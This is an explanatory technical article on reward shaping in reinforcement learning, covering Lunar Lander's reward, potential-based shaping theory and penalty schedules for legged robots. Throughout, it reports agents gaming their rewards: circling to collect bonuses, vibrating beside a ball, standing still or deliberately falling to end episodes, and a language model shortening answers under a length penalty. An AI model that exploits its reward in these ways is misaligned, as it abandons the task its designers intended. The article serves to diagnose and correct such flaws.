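# When shaping rewards outweigh the task reward: finding and correcting the reward terms that drive a learned policy

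## Rewards made of several terms, and why shaping terms are added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A designer writes the reward, often as a sum of terms. Some terms, called the task reward, measure the result the designer wants. Others, called shaping terms, are bonuses and penalties added to guide or speed up learning. The agent trains on the total, which doesn't show how much each term contributed. A shaping term can therefore determine the agent's behavior, and the agent can collect a high reward without doing its task well.

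### States, actions and values

A small robot moves along a corridor with a charging dock at one end. Its state at each step is its distance from the dock, and its possible actions are to move one square towards the dock or one square away. Every move earns a reward of −1 for the effort. A move that ends at the dock earns a further 10 and finishes the episode, which is one run of the task. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

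Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, gamma, is a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the reward lies in the future. With gamma at 0.9, ten points two steps away are worth 8.1 now. The action value, or Q-value, is usually defined as the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

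Suppose the robot is two squares from the dock and its policy is to head straight for it. A step towards the dock gives a reward of −1 and leaves one more move, which gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the step's value is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. A step away leaves three more moves, so its value is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9, or about 3.85. An agent that picks the action with the higher value therefore moves towards the dock. Each value combines the reward for arriving and the penalty for moving into a single number. MacGlashan and colleagues write a reward of this kind as a weighted sum, R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a), where s is the state, a is the action, and the designer sets each weight w.

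### Why a task reward alone is hard to learn from

If we remove the penalty for moving and replace the corridor with a whole building, the robot earns nothing until it first reaches the dock by chance. Until then, the reward gives it no reason to prefer one action over another. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews the ways a reward can make learning difficult. It may be sparse, as when a robot arm registers success only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in place. It may be delayed, which makes it hard to work out which earlier actions deserved the credit, or so coarse that a whole run gets a single score.

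Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that algorithms relying on random exploration alone can need exponentially many trials, and that even the best general-purpose exploration methods must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, a 2019 paper on planetary landers, gives a practical example. It considers rewarding the agent only for a soft, upright landing on target. Firing the engines at random almost never produces such a landing, so the agent would not receive the reward in any realistic number of episodes. The paper therefore uses a shaping reward at every step, with a bonus at the end for a landing within set limits.

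Shaping terms let an agent learn from its early actions. For example, the robot in the building can learn from its first few moves if it earns a point for each metre nearer the dock. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies to one side. Good shaping lets the agent ignore the half without the goal, whereas it would otherwise search nearly all of the maze.

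Removing a single shaping term can prevent an agent from learning a task. *MIMEx* (2023), a paper on exploration methods, includes a simulated task in which a robot arm must pick up an object. An ordinary agent succeeded more than 80% of the time with all the shaping terms, but failed completely when one was removed. Adding the paper's own exploration bonus restored some of the success. So the missing term had mattered because it led the agent to the goal, and another source of guidance could partly replace it. The result does not show how much that term influences the agent's decisions once it has learned the task.

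Designers still build rewards this way. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026) rewards a rocket for progress towards the pad and penalises it for flying too fast for the remaining distance and height. Local and terminal terms refine the touchdown and penalise rotation, thrust and time. Softer directional terms favour pointing the thrust towards the pad, or against the motion when the rocket is moving too fast. The stated aim is to make a distant objective learnable without prescribing a fixed trajectory.

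### Stating the task, guiding the learner, judging the result

A reward with shaping terms has to express the goal and also steer the learner towards it. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook recommends only the first, saying that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues quote this maxim and observe that practice seldom follows it, because rewards that contain only the task are often too sparse to learn from. They describe using the reward for both purposes as overloading the reward function. Designers mostly find the balance by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used this method for their most recent reward function.

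Their test problem shows how the two jobs can conflict. An agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, so some reward for having drunk is a sensible hint. But if being hungry and not thirsty earns as much reward as having eaten, the best policy under that reward is to walk to the water and drink for the rest of the episode.

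The task measure is the score by which people judge the finished policy, and it need not appear in the reward. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) formally separates the two. Its outer objective scores a complete run for success and is not used in training, while its inner objective is the discounted sum of shaped rewards that the agent maximises. In the classical account of shaping that Bahrpeyma describes, the agent trains on the task reward plus shaping, and evaluators then score it on the task reward alone, so the task reward is also the task measure. This is adequate only if the task reward captures everything the designer cares about, and in the best-known test case it does not.

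### The Lunar Lander reward

Research on this problem often uses Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, the craft starts at the top centre of the screen, above a landing pad, with a random push. Its state is eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. At each step the agent can do nothing, fire the main engine, or fire the left or right side engine. The episode ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest, or after 1,000 steps if none of these happens first.

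The simulator's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, fixes the reward exactly. It first gives every state a score:

score = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 for each leg in contact

Tilt is the angle from upright in radians, so a lean of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, lowers the score by 10. Distance and speed are in the simulator's own scaled units, in which the craft starts 1.41 above the pad. An ordinary step then pays

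reward = score of the new state − score of the old state − 0.30 if the main engine fires − 0.03 if a side engine fires

On the last step, the simulator replaces this amount with −100 for a crash or for leaving the screen, or +100 for coming to rest. A comment at the top of the code describes the 100 points as additional, but the code overwrites the last step's shaping reward and fuel penalty. A breakdown of the reward by term should therefore follow the code.

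| Term | What it pays | Sort | Net amount over a good landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming to rest | +100, last step only | Task reward | +100 |
| Crashing or leaving the screen | −100, last step only | Task reward | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.30 per step of firing | Cost | About −30 with the side engines, for the simulator's hand-written pilot |
| Side engines | −0.03 per step of firing | Cost | Included above |
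| Distance | 100 × the reduction in distance | Shaping | About +141 |
| Speed | 100 × the reduction in speed | Shaping | Depends on the opening push |
| Tilt | 100 × the reduction in tilt | Shaping | About 0, since the craft starts and ends upright |
| Legs | +10 on contact, −10 on losing it | Shaping | +20 |

Researchers divide the reward into different numbers of terms, but they agree on which terms are shaping. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the simulator that reports the reward as four separate numbers, has one for the crash or landing, one for all the shaping together and one for each kind of fuel. MacGlashan and colleagues count each leg, the tilt, the position and the velocity as separate shaping rewards. Whether the fuel penalties belong to the task is debatable. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the task as landing in the centre of the zone on as little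 fuel as possible, which would include them, but the simulated fuel is unlimited and a landing counts however much fuel it uses. Treating the fuel penalties as a separate class is clearest.

In the table, the lander earns its final +100 for coming to rest anywhere, on the pad or off it. Only the distance term, a shaping term, ties the reward to the pad, so if the designer wants landings on the pad, part of the task is expressed only through shaping. Measures of task success differ accordingly. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026) counts an episode as a success when it ends with the lander at rest. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measure the share of runs in which at least one leg touches down on the pad. The official documentation counts an episode as solved at 200 points or more, a total that includes the shaping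 terms.

Muslimani and colleagues also show that an agent's performance can depend heavily on the reward weights. They asked practitioners to choose weights for the lander's eight reward features, then trained agents on the resulting rewards. Agents trained on the default reward landed on the pad in every test run. For the five practitioners who worked without the study's alignment score, the average success rate was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which is what one perfect reward function and four complete failures would give. The group is small, but all five held advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work.

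### What the total leaves out

Over a good landing, the distance term alone adds 141 points, more than the 100-point landing bonus. An older version of the Farama Foundation's page listed the reward for moving from the top of the screen to rest on the pad as 100 to 140 points, before the bonus. Discounting makes the distance term even larger relative to the bonus, because the distance reward arrives throughout the descent and the bonus arrives only at the end. If a descent takes 300 steps and gamma is 0.99, the bonus is worth about 5 points at the start, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The distance reward for a steady descent is worth about 45.

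Rewards that come rarely and late can also be hard for a learned model to predict. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a predictive model of the lander on episodes flown by people, then used a planner to search it for good sequences of actions. For crashes, the model predicted a reward of −7 to −10 instead of the true −100. As a result, the planner was guided by the shaping terms, which favour slow, straight descents. Because the errors came from the learned model, the result does not apply directly to an agent that learns its policy from real episodes.

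A trained lander's total score doesn't show which of these terms decides what it does. Leaving aside the credit for slowing down, one lander might come to rest on the pad after 233 steps of main-engine fire and collect 141 + 20 + 100 − 70 = 191 points. Another might fire for only 100 steps, settle on level ground 0.4 units to the side, well clear of the pad, and also collect 101 + 20 + 100 − 30 = 191. Even listing the points from each term would not be enough, because a choice between two actions depends on the difference in their expected reward, and a term can add many points but add the same number whichever action the agent takes. Ordinary action values give that difference, as the robot's 7.1 and 3.85 did, but only for all terms combined. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues trained landers with a separate value for each term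 and were surprised to find the shaping terms in almost complete control, even in agents that consistently landed safely.

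## Checking on paper whether a shaping term changes the best policy

A designer can establish before any training that some shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form such a term must take. The designer gives every state s a score, Φ(s), which researchers call its potential. A step from state s to the next state s′ then pays

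F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. A policy is optimal if it earns the highest expected discounted total from every state. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal for the task reward plus F is also optimal for the task reward alone, and the other way round. The scores can come from a careful estimate or a poor guess, and the theorem holds either way.

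### Why the scores cancel

Take an episode of three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The score of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times multiplied by γ, so it cancels. The score of s₂ cancels in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N steps the sum is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the scores stay within fixed limits. If the run ends, the designer has to set the last state's score to zero to remove that term. Either way the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) in total, and the agent can't change that amount because it is already in s₀ when it makes its first choice.

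In the corridor robot example, with γ at 0.9 and the robot two squares from the dock, a step towards the dock had a value of 7.1 and a step away had a value of 3.85. If each state's score is minus its distance from the dock, stepping towards the dock gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. The final move gives 1, which is discounted to 0.9, so the shaping adds 2 in total. Stepping away gives −0.7, and the three moves back give 1.2, 1.1 and 1. After discounting, these also add up to 2. The two values become 9.1 and 5.85, and the gap between them is the same as before.

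In general, the action value with shaping equals the action value without it, minus Φ(s). Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that this holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that is slightly worse than the best is therefore worse by the same amount with or without the shaping, which matters because trained agents are seldom exactly optimal. The result also holds when the environment is random, since the scores cancel along every path the agent might take.

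A component value is the action value computed from one reward term alone, under the policy the agent learned from the summed reward. By the same identity, the component value of an exact potential-based term is −Φ(s) for every action in state s. If Φ(s) were −1,000, the component value would be 1,000, but the term would still give the agent no reason to prefer any action. If a trained agent's component values for such a term do differ between actions, either the agent has estimated them badly or the code breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

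### Bonuses that an agent can collect again and again

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned the bonus whenever it was heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest of the circle.

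Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If a shaping term adds 3 points for each move toward the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so a round trip earns 1 point. The agent can repeat the round trip without limit and earn more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. If the shaping term is instead the change in a score assigned to each position, such as 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still adds 3 points, but a move back subtracts 3. The round trip then loses 2 points, the same as without shaping.

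Discounting limits the total reward from the loop, so the same reward code can have a different best policy depending on γ. With γ at 0.99, endless round trips are worth about 51 points, while going straight to the goal from the far end of the row is worth about 103, so the best policy is to finish. With γ at 0.999, the round trips are worth about 501 points, and the best policy is to keep looping and never reach the goal.

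*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells a similar case from Ng and colleagues, in which a football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Suppose each new touch earns 1 point and moving away earns nothing. With γ at 0.99, touching the ball every second step is worth about 50 points, so shooting is better only if a goal is worth more. Now suppose the robot has a score of 1 when in contact with the ball and 0 otherwise, and its shaping reward is γ times the new score minus the old one. Making contact earns 0.99, and losing it on the next step earns −1, which discounts to −0.99, so the robot gains nothing by vibrating.

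Designers can also shrink the bonus until looping is no longer the best policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) mention balancing reward sizes this way for a bicycle agent that gets a bonus for staying upright, but describe it as tricky in practice. Forbes and colleagues instead convert arbitrary bonuses into a potential-based form.

A term can fail this test and still do no harm. Ng and colleagues proved that only potential-based shaping is safe for every environment and task reward. Other terms may be safe in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's best policies. For example, if the corridor robot earns 1 point for each step towards the dock and loses no extra points for stepping away, every round trip still loses a point because of the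 effort, so its best policy is still to go straight to the dock.

### A missing discount factor

Many designers write the shaping as a plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the exact form plus a remainder:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets does not change the best policy. The remainder is an extra reward on every step, equal to (1 − γ) times the score of the state the agent has just reached. The agent therefore keeps gaining reward while it stays in states with positive scores and keeps losing reward while it stays in states with negative ones.

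The remainder can change which action is best. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent is in a state with a score of 50. It can finish the task for 10 points, moving to an end state with a score of zero, or it can stay where it is forever. Under the exact form, finishing gives 10 − 50 = −40. Staying gives −0.5 on every step, a discounted total of −50, so the agent finishes. Under the plain difference, finishing still gives −40 but staying gives 0, so the agent never finishes.

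Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that shaping with the plain difference in scores does not always preserve the best policy. To preserve it, a designer would have to fit the scores to the environment's transitions. The problem disappears when γ is exactly 1, because the plain and discounted differences are then the same.

### A score left over at the end of an episode

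Grześ focuses on the amount γ^N Φ(s_N), which remains when an episode stops. In his example, an agent in a state with a score of zero can choose between two endings. One has a task reward of 0 and a score of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a score of 10. With shaping, the returns are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no task reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. Unlike the starting score, this leftover amount can affect the agent's choices, because those choices determine where an episode ends.

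The remedy is to set the score to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The shaping reward for the last step is then −Φ of the state before it, which cancels what the agent gained by reaching a high score. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last step's shaping reward to zero. That doesn't work, because the score of the next-to-last state is then never subtracted, and the same distortion moves back by one step.

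A time limit also counts as an ending if the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as the end of the run. The score of the state where the run stops must then be zero for that run, though the same state keeps its usual score in runs that pass through it. Some algorithms instead add an estimate of what the agent would have earned after the cut-off. For those, the sum continues past the cut-off and the usual score is correct.

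The leftover matters less in longer runs because discounting shrinks it. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) proves that a long enough time limit preserves the best policy even when the final score isn't zero. The limit must be longer when the gap between the best policy and the next best is smaller. The paper's formula gives a limit of about 530 steps if the gap is 1 point, scores run from 0 to 100, the task reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99.

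### The Lunar Lander calculation

Smolyanskiy and Shock label the Lunar Lander's shaping potential-based, but it is a plain difference of scores with no discount factor γ. The simulator has no access to the agent's γ. Plangym, a software library with a faster version of the simulator, leaves γ out too. The final +100 or −100 also replaces the last step's shaping, so the score of the state just before the end is never subtracted from the total reward.

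For an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to three parts:

- −Φ(s₀), which has no effect on any choice;
- (1 − γ) times the score of each later state before the end, discounted in the usual way;
- γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)), the end term.

A craft that is upright, motionless and one unit from the pad has a score of −100. With γ at 0.99, omitting the discount factor from the shaping term lowers the craft's reward by 1 point for every step it spends there, while the landing bonus, 300 steps away, is discounted to only about 4.9.

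To compare two actions, suppose the craft can either start a steady descent now or wait one step first, and that its score rises evenly from −100 to 20 over the 300 steps of the descent. The descent gives 0.4 points of shaping per step, with a discounted total of about 38. Waiting one step reduces that total by 1%, or 0.38 points, but reduces the discounted value of the landing bonus by only 0.05 points. Under the exact form, the shaping would give 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point for the waiting step. With the score set to zero at the end, this would exactly offset the loss from delaying the rest of the shaping.

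| γ | Charge per step at a score of −100 | Present value of a landing bonus 300 steps away | Shaping lost by waiting one step | Landing bonus lost by waiting one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 22.2 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 74.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Far from the pad, then, shaping can plausibly dominate, meaning that differences in the shaping reward between actions determine which one the agent chooses. At γ = 0.99, shaping gives the agent nearly eight times as strong an incentive to hurry as the landing bonus does. At γ = 0.999, that advantage almost disappears, so the discount factor affects which term dominates even though it doesn't appear in the reward code.

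Near touchdown, by contrast, the missing discount factor matters much less than the task reward. A motionless, upright craft 0.05 units above the pad has a score of −5, so the missing factor subtracts 0.05 points per step. A landing bonus 10 steps away is worth about 90, and delaying it by one step reduces its value by 0.9 points. A crash would replace that bonus with an equally large penalty. The missing discount factor therefore can't by itself explain why Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues found that the shaping terms almost completely controlled landers that landed safely. The end term and errors in the learned values may contribute. One engine firing may also change the chance of a crash so little that the task reward barely distinguishes between the actions.

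The end term is also useful because it rewards landing on the pad. The craft's score is 20 when it rests on the pad with both legs down, and −20 when it rests on level ground 0.4 units to the side. No later reward cancels this 40-point difference, and it arrives at almost the same time as the landing bonus, so discounting shrinks both alike. If a designer added the missing γ and set the final score to zero, the theorem would apply in full. The best policy would then be the best one for the ±100 and the fuel penalties alone, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the pad unless flying there saved fuel or avoided a crash.

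### The same best policy, learned faster or slower

Exact shaping still affects training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compared two agents that use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of every action value and corrects it after each step. One agent receives potential-based shaping. The other receives none, but its initial estimate for every action in a state s is higher by Φ(s).

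After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The gap between this target and the current estimate includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for both agents. The agent with shaping receives this amount as part of its reward, while the other agent's estimates for s′ and s started higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents therefore make the same corrections, and their estimates always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, any rule that chooses actions by comparing the estimates makes the same choices for both agents. Wiewiora extends the result to related methods and recommends setting the initial estimates directly when the states can be listed in a table.

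Exact shaping thus amounts to a set of first guesses that experience gradually corrects. Canonaco and colleagues proved a similar result for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In these methods, the score acts as a baseline, a reference value that the method subtracts from its results to reduce noise.

Poor initial value estimates can make learning very slow, even when the shaping scores are ideal. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) set each state's score to its true optimal value on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps, while agents that started at zero converged fast. With these scores, the best action earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less. If the estimates start too low, the first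 action the agent tries looks good even when it is wrong. If they start too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before the best one stands out.

To fix this, they shift every score except those of end states by the same constant. A shift of b/(γ − 1) adds b to the reward of each ordinary step and does not change the best policy. They tested this on a grid with a reward only at the goal, using initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the shift that matched the initial estimate led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

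The results were less reliable when the agent lost 1 point per step. Runs with the matching shift either converged very quickly or failed completely. With initial estimates of zero and γ = 0.95, that shift lowers every score by 20, so the agent gets about 20 extra points whenever an episode ends, even by time limit. Some agents kept returning to a state where an episode had once timed out. The shift also mattered for neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the score. The agent solved the task reliably with only two of the shifts they tried, b = 0 and b = 1, and did best with b = 1, which offsets the 1-point penalty per step.

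They also point out that exact shaping can penalize small improvements. With γ at 0.99, a step that raises the score from 100 to 101 gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. The best policy doesn't change, but an agent at the start of training receives a penalty for progress. A plain difference would give +1, which may be one reason designers leave γ out.

### A checklist for a shaping term

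1. Set γ to 1 and add up the term around a path that returns to its starting state. If the total is not zero, the term is not a difference of scores. Then work out, with the real γ and all the other rewards included, what repeating the loop for ever would earn, and compare that with finishing the task.
2. Look for γ in the shaping code and check that it has the same value as in the learning algorithm. If it is missing, multiply a typical score by (1 − γ) and compare the result with what one step's delay takes off the task reward.
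3. List every way an episode can end, including time limits, and check that the code uses a score of zero in each case where the learner treats the run as over.
4. Check what happens to the reward between the environment and the learner. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation and replay buffers, which store old steps for reuse, among the features of modern training that call for a fresh look at the guarantee. If the scores change during training, for example, stored steps may still carry shaping rewards from the old ones.
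5. Ask whether the score expresses part of the task, as the distance to the pad does. If so, put that part into the task reward before correcting the shaping.
6. If a term fails any of these checks, measure its effect in the trained agent before removing it. A reward difference explanation, which lists term by term how much more one action is expected to earn than another, can show whether the term decides anything.

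## Penalties that teach an agent to stand still, wait or end the episode early

Robot designers usually penalise energy use, fast joint movement, slipping feet and jerky control. These penalties are not potential-based, since a robot that walks in a loop is still penalised for every step. The penalties can lead an agent to stand still, end the episode early, or wait until the last moment to do its task. The amounts in the worked examples below are invented for illustration.

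### Standing still

Suppose a legged robot can earn up to 1 point per step for matching a commanded speed. Early in training its gait is clumsy, so it earns 0.3 per step for tracking the command and loses 0.5 in penalties, a net of −0.2. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a constant reward per step adds up to 100 times that reward, so the clumsy gait has a return of −20. Standing still has a return of 0 if it earns no reward and incurs no penalties. A practised gait might earn 0.9 per step and lose 0.4, for a return of +50. The best policy is still to walk, but the agent may never find it, because its first attempts at walking all score worse than standing still.

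Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem with a small four-legged robot. Their reward has one positive term, for matching the commanded velocity. It subtracts penalties for low foot clearance, slipping, body tilt and bounce, departures from the starting pose, power loss and abrupt control. They observed that the agent may learn to neglect the velocity reward and stand still, since this keeps several penalties low at once. The clearance and slip penalties grow with foot speed, and the pose penalty grows with distance from the starting pose, so a robot that holds that pose incurs almost no penalty except for the power it needs to stay up.

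A motionless robot may also collect much of the tracking reward. In Solo12, this reward is proportional to e^(−error²), where the error is the gap between commanded and actual velocity. If the command is 0.5 metres per second straight ahead, standing still earns 78% of the full reward. At 1.5 metres per second, it earns 11%. Training on Solo12 starts with low commanded speeds, where standing still earns nearly as much of this reward as walking. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), a study of robot design, divides the squared error by 0.25, which cuts the reward for standing still to 37% when the commanded speed is 0.5 metres per second.

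Agents can also learn to stand still because the penalty for it is too small. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects entries to a challenge on controlling a simulated skeleton. One team found that its agents learned to stand still under the original reward, so it multiplied the penalty for moving at the wrong velocity by 8 and capped it at 12. Standing still then gave a slightly negative reward, while moving at the right velocity still gave 10.

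In the logs, the total reward climbs early and then levels off. Episodes run to the time limit, the penalties shrink to almost zero, and the tracking reward stays at the level a motionless robot would earn. In the video, the robot holds its pose. A trainer who sees only the total could mistake this for slow learning, so scoring a policy that does nothing and comparing it with the learned policy helps.

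### Raising the penalties during training

The usual remedy is to start with small penalties and increase them during training. Aractingi and colleagues multiply all the penalties by a factor that rises steadily from 0 to 1. In the example above, a factor of 0.2 reduces the clumsy gait's penalties from 0.5 to 0.1, so walking earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per step, which is more than standing still earns. The agent first learns to follow the command with any gait, then refines its gait as the penalties grow.

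*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes standing still as a good local minimum when motion carries a high penalty. Its method multiplies the penalties by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor starts low enough to prevent the initial tendency to stand still and almost reaches 1 by the end of training. The terms that express the objective stay at full strength throughout.

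To test their training schedule, Aractingi and colleagues plotted each reward term separately, averaging three runs per set-up. Agents trained without the schedule kept their penalties low but tracked the commanded velocity poorly. They also learned more slowly and varied more between runs. Agents trained on the tracking reward alone tracked well but did not keep the penalties low. The penalty schedule was not enough by itself, because agents that had it but trained on rough ground from the start also tracked poorly.

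A schedule changes the objective during training. In the example, once the factor passes 0.6, standing still again earns more reward than walking unless the gait has improved by then. The agent may also learn wasteful gaits while the penalties are weak and have to unlearn them later.

Some designers tie the increase to performance instead of time. *GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a quadruped to place its feet on a sequence of targets. Penalties for wrong or broken contacts start at zero and rise with the difficulty level, which goes up when the robot completes at least 10 stages of the sequence and down when it completes fewer than 5. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues, 2026) uses both time and performance. For some of the bicycle robot's stunts, some penalties start at or near zero and jump to full weight after 2,000 or 5,000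 training iterations. For others, including front flips, the penalties switch on after the robot first completes the manoeuvre.

A schedule doesn't remove the final trade-off between penalties and task performance, because the penalties still end at full weight. If standing still is the best policy at full weight, a schedule can only delay that outcome. Aractingi and colleagues varied the weight of the power-loss penalty and tested the robot in simulation at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second. Raising the weight from 0 to 4 cut average power from 17.7 to 10.2 watts but increased the velocity error from 0.079 to 0.145 metres per second. They report that training failed at weights above 10.

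### Ending the episode early

Many simulators end the episode when a robot falls. This saves training time and, as *DeepMimic* (2018) explains, keeps early training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground. But it also lets the agent avoid further penalties by falling.

Suppose a robot gets a net reward of −0.5 per step whatever it does, because it hasn't yet learned to earn more than it loses. With γ at 0.99, its expected return from continuing indefinitely is −0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = −50. If a fall carries a 10-point penalty and ends the episode, falling immediately gives a return 40 points higher. A length penalty can similarly push a language model to cut its answers short.

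The sign of the reward matters because an agent receives zero reward after an episode ends. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that idealised agents seek death if rewards are negative and avoid it if rewards are positive. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, reduces the choice to three states. An agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. It should keep going if every step gives +1 and end the episode if every step gives −1. Adding the same constant to every reward can therefore reverse the best policy when the agent controls how long an episode lasts.

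*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows how penalties can teach an agent to end the episode early in a pendulum balancing task. The simulator ended an episode when the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians from vertical. With costs alone, this rule created a false optimum in which the policy drove the pendulum past the limit to avoid further costs. With non-negative rewards, the same rule helped because it removed the false optimum of hanging downwards. The paper warns that ending episodes early can do harm when a reward mixes positive and negative terms without balancing them well.

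When an agent learns to end episodes early, its episodes get shorter in the logs while its total reward improves. A robot that stumbles for 200 steps and then falls scores −110 before discounting, while one that falls after 10 steps scores −15. On video, the robot topples or dives almost immediately. Episodes can also be short because the agent finishes the task quickly, so the trainer has to check success as well. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared agents that learned from demonstrations under rewards of different signs. In a task with several possible endings, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often. Agents with positive rewards ran every episode to the time limit and failed to learn the task.

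One remedy is a larger penalty for ending early. *EFGCL* (2026), on dynamic robot motions, subtracts 100 points when the robot's trunk touches the ground. That would be enough in the example above, but with γ at 0.999 the same loss of 0.5 per step would total −500 after discounting, and falling would again give the higher return. A large fall penalty can also keep an agent from walking at all.

Another remedy is an alive bonus, a fixed reward for every step before the episode ends. Fahmi and colleagues end an episode whenever the bicycle robot breaks a safety limit. They rely on the average reward per step being positive, so that ending early means missing out on reward. Their jumping policy earns 10 points per step for staying alive, up to 6 for being near its goal and up to 1.5 for heading towards it.

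When some actions are more likely than others to end the episode, the bonus favours caution. Ignoring the smaller terms, a robot earns about 10 points per step if it stays far from its goal and at most 17.5 if it gets there. If a failed jump ends the episode at once, jumping has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above 10/17.5, or 57%. Fahmi and colleagues start the robot on flat ground and raise the obstacles as it succeeds, which should keep that chance high.

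*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that on stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tend to halt in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. A common remedy is to reward the robot for reaching a position beyond the obstacle. The robot in this paper has no odometry and cannot track its own position, so its designers could not use this reward. Atanassov and colleagues give an alive bonus but end the episode if the robot makes no progress for 8 seconds, which limits the bonus it can earn by standing still.

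### Clipping a negative total to zero

Designers can also remove the incentive to fall by replacing any negative total with zero. Bohlinger and Peters still do this in 2026, in a reward for up to 50 kinds of walking robot. At each step they add the tracking rewards, a small alive reward and 19 penalties, and set the sum to zero if it is negative. After this clipping, they add a second alive reward. Without it, a robot whose total stayed below zero would receive zero whether it stood or fell, and would have no reason to stay upright. They also schedule the penalties and both alive rewards, scaling them by a coefficient that rises as performance improves.

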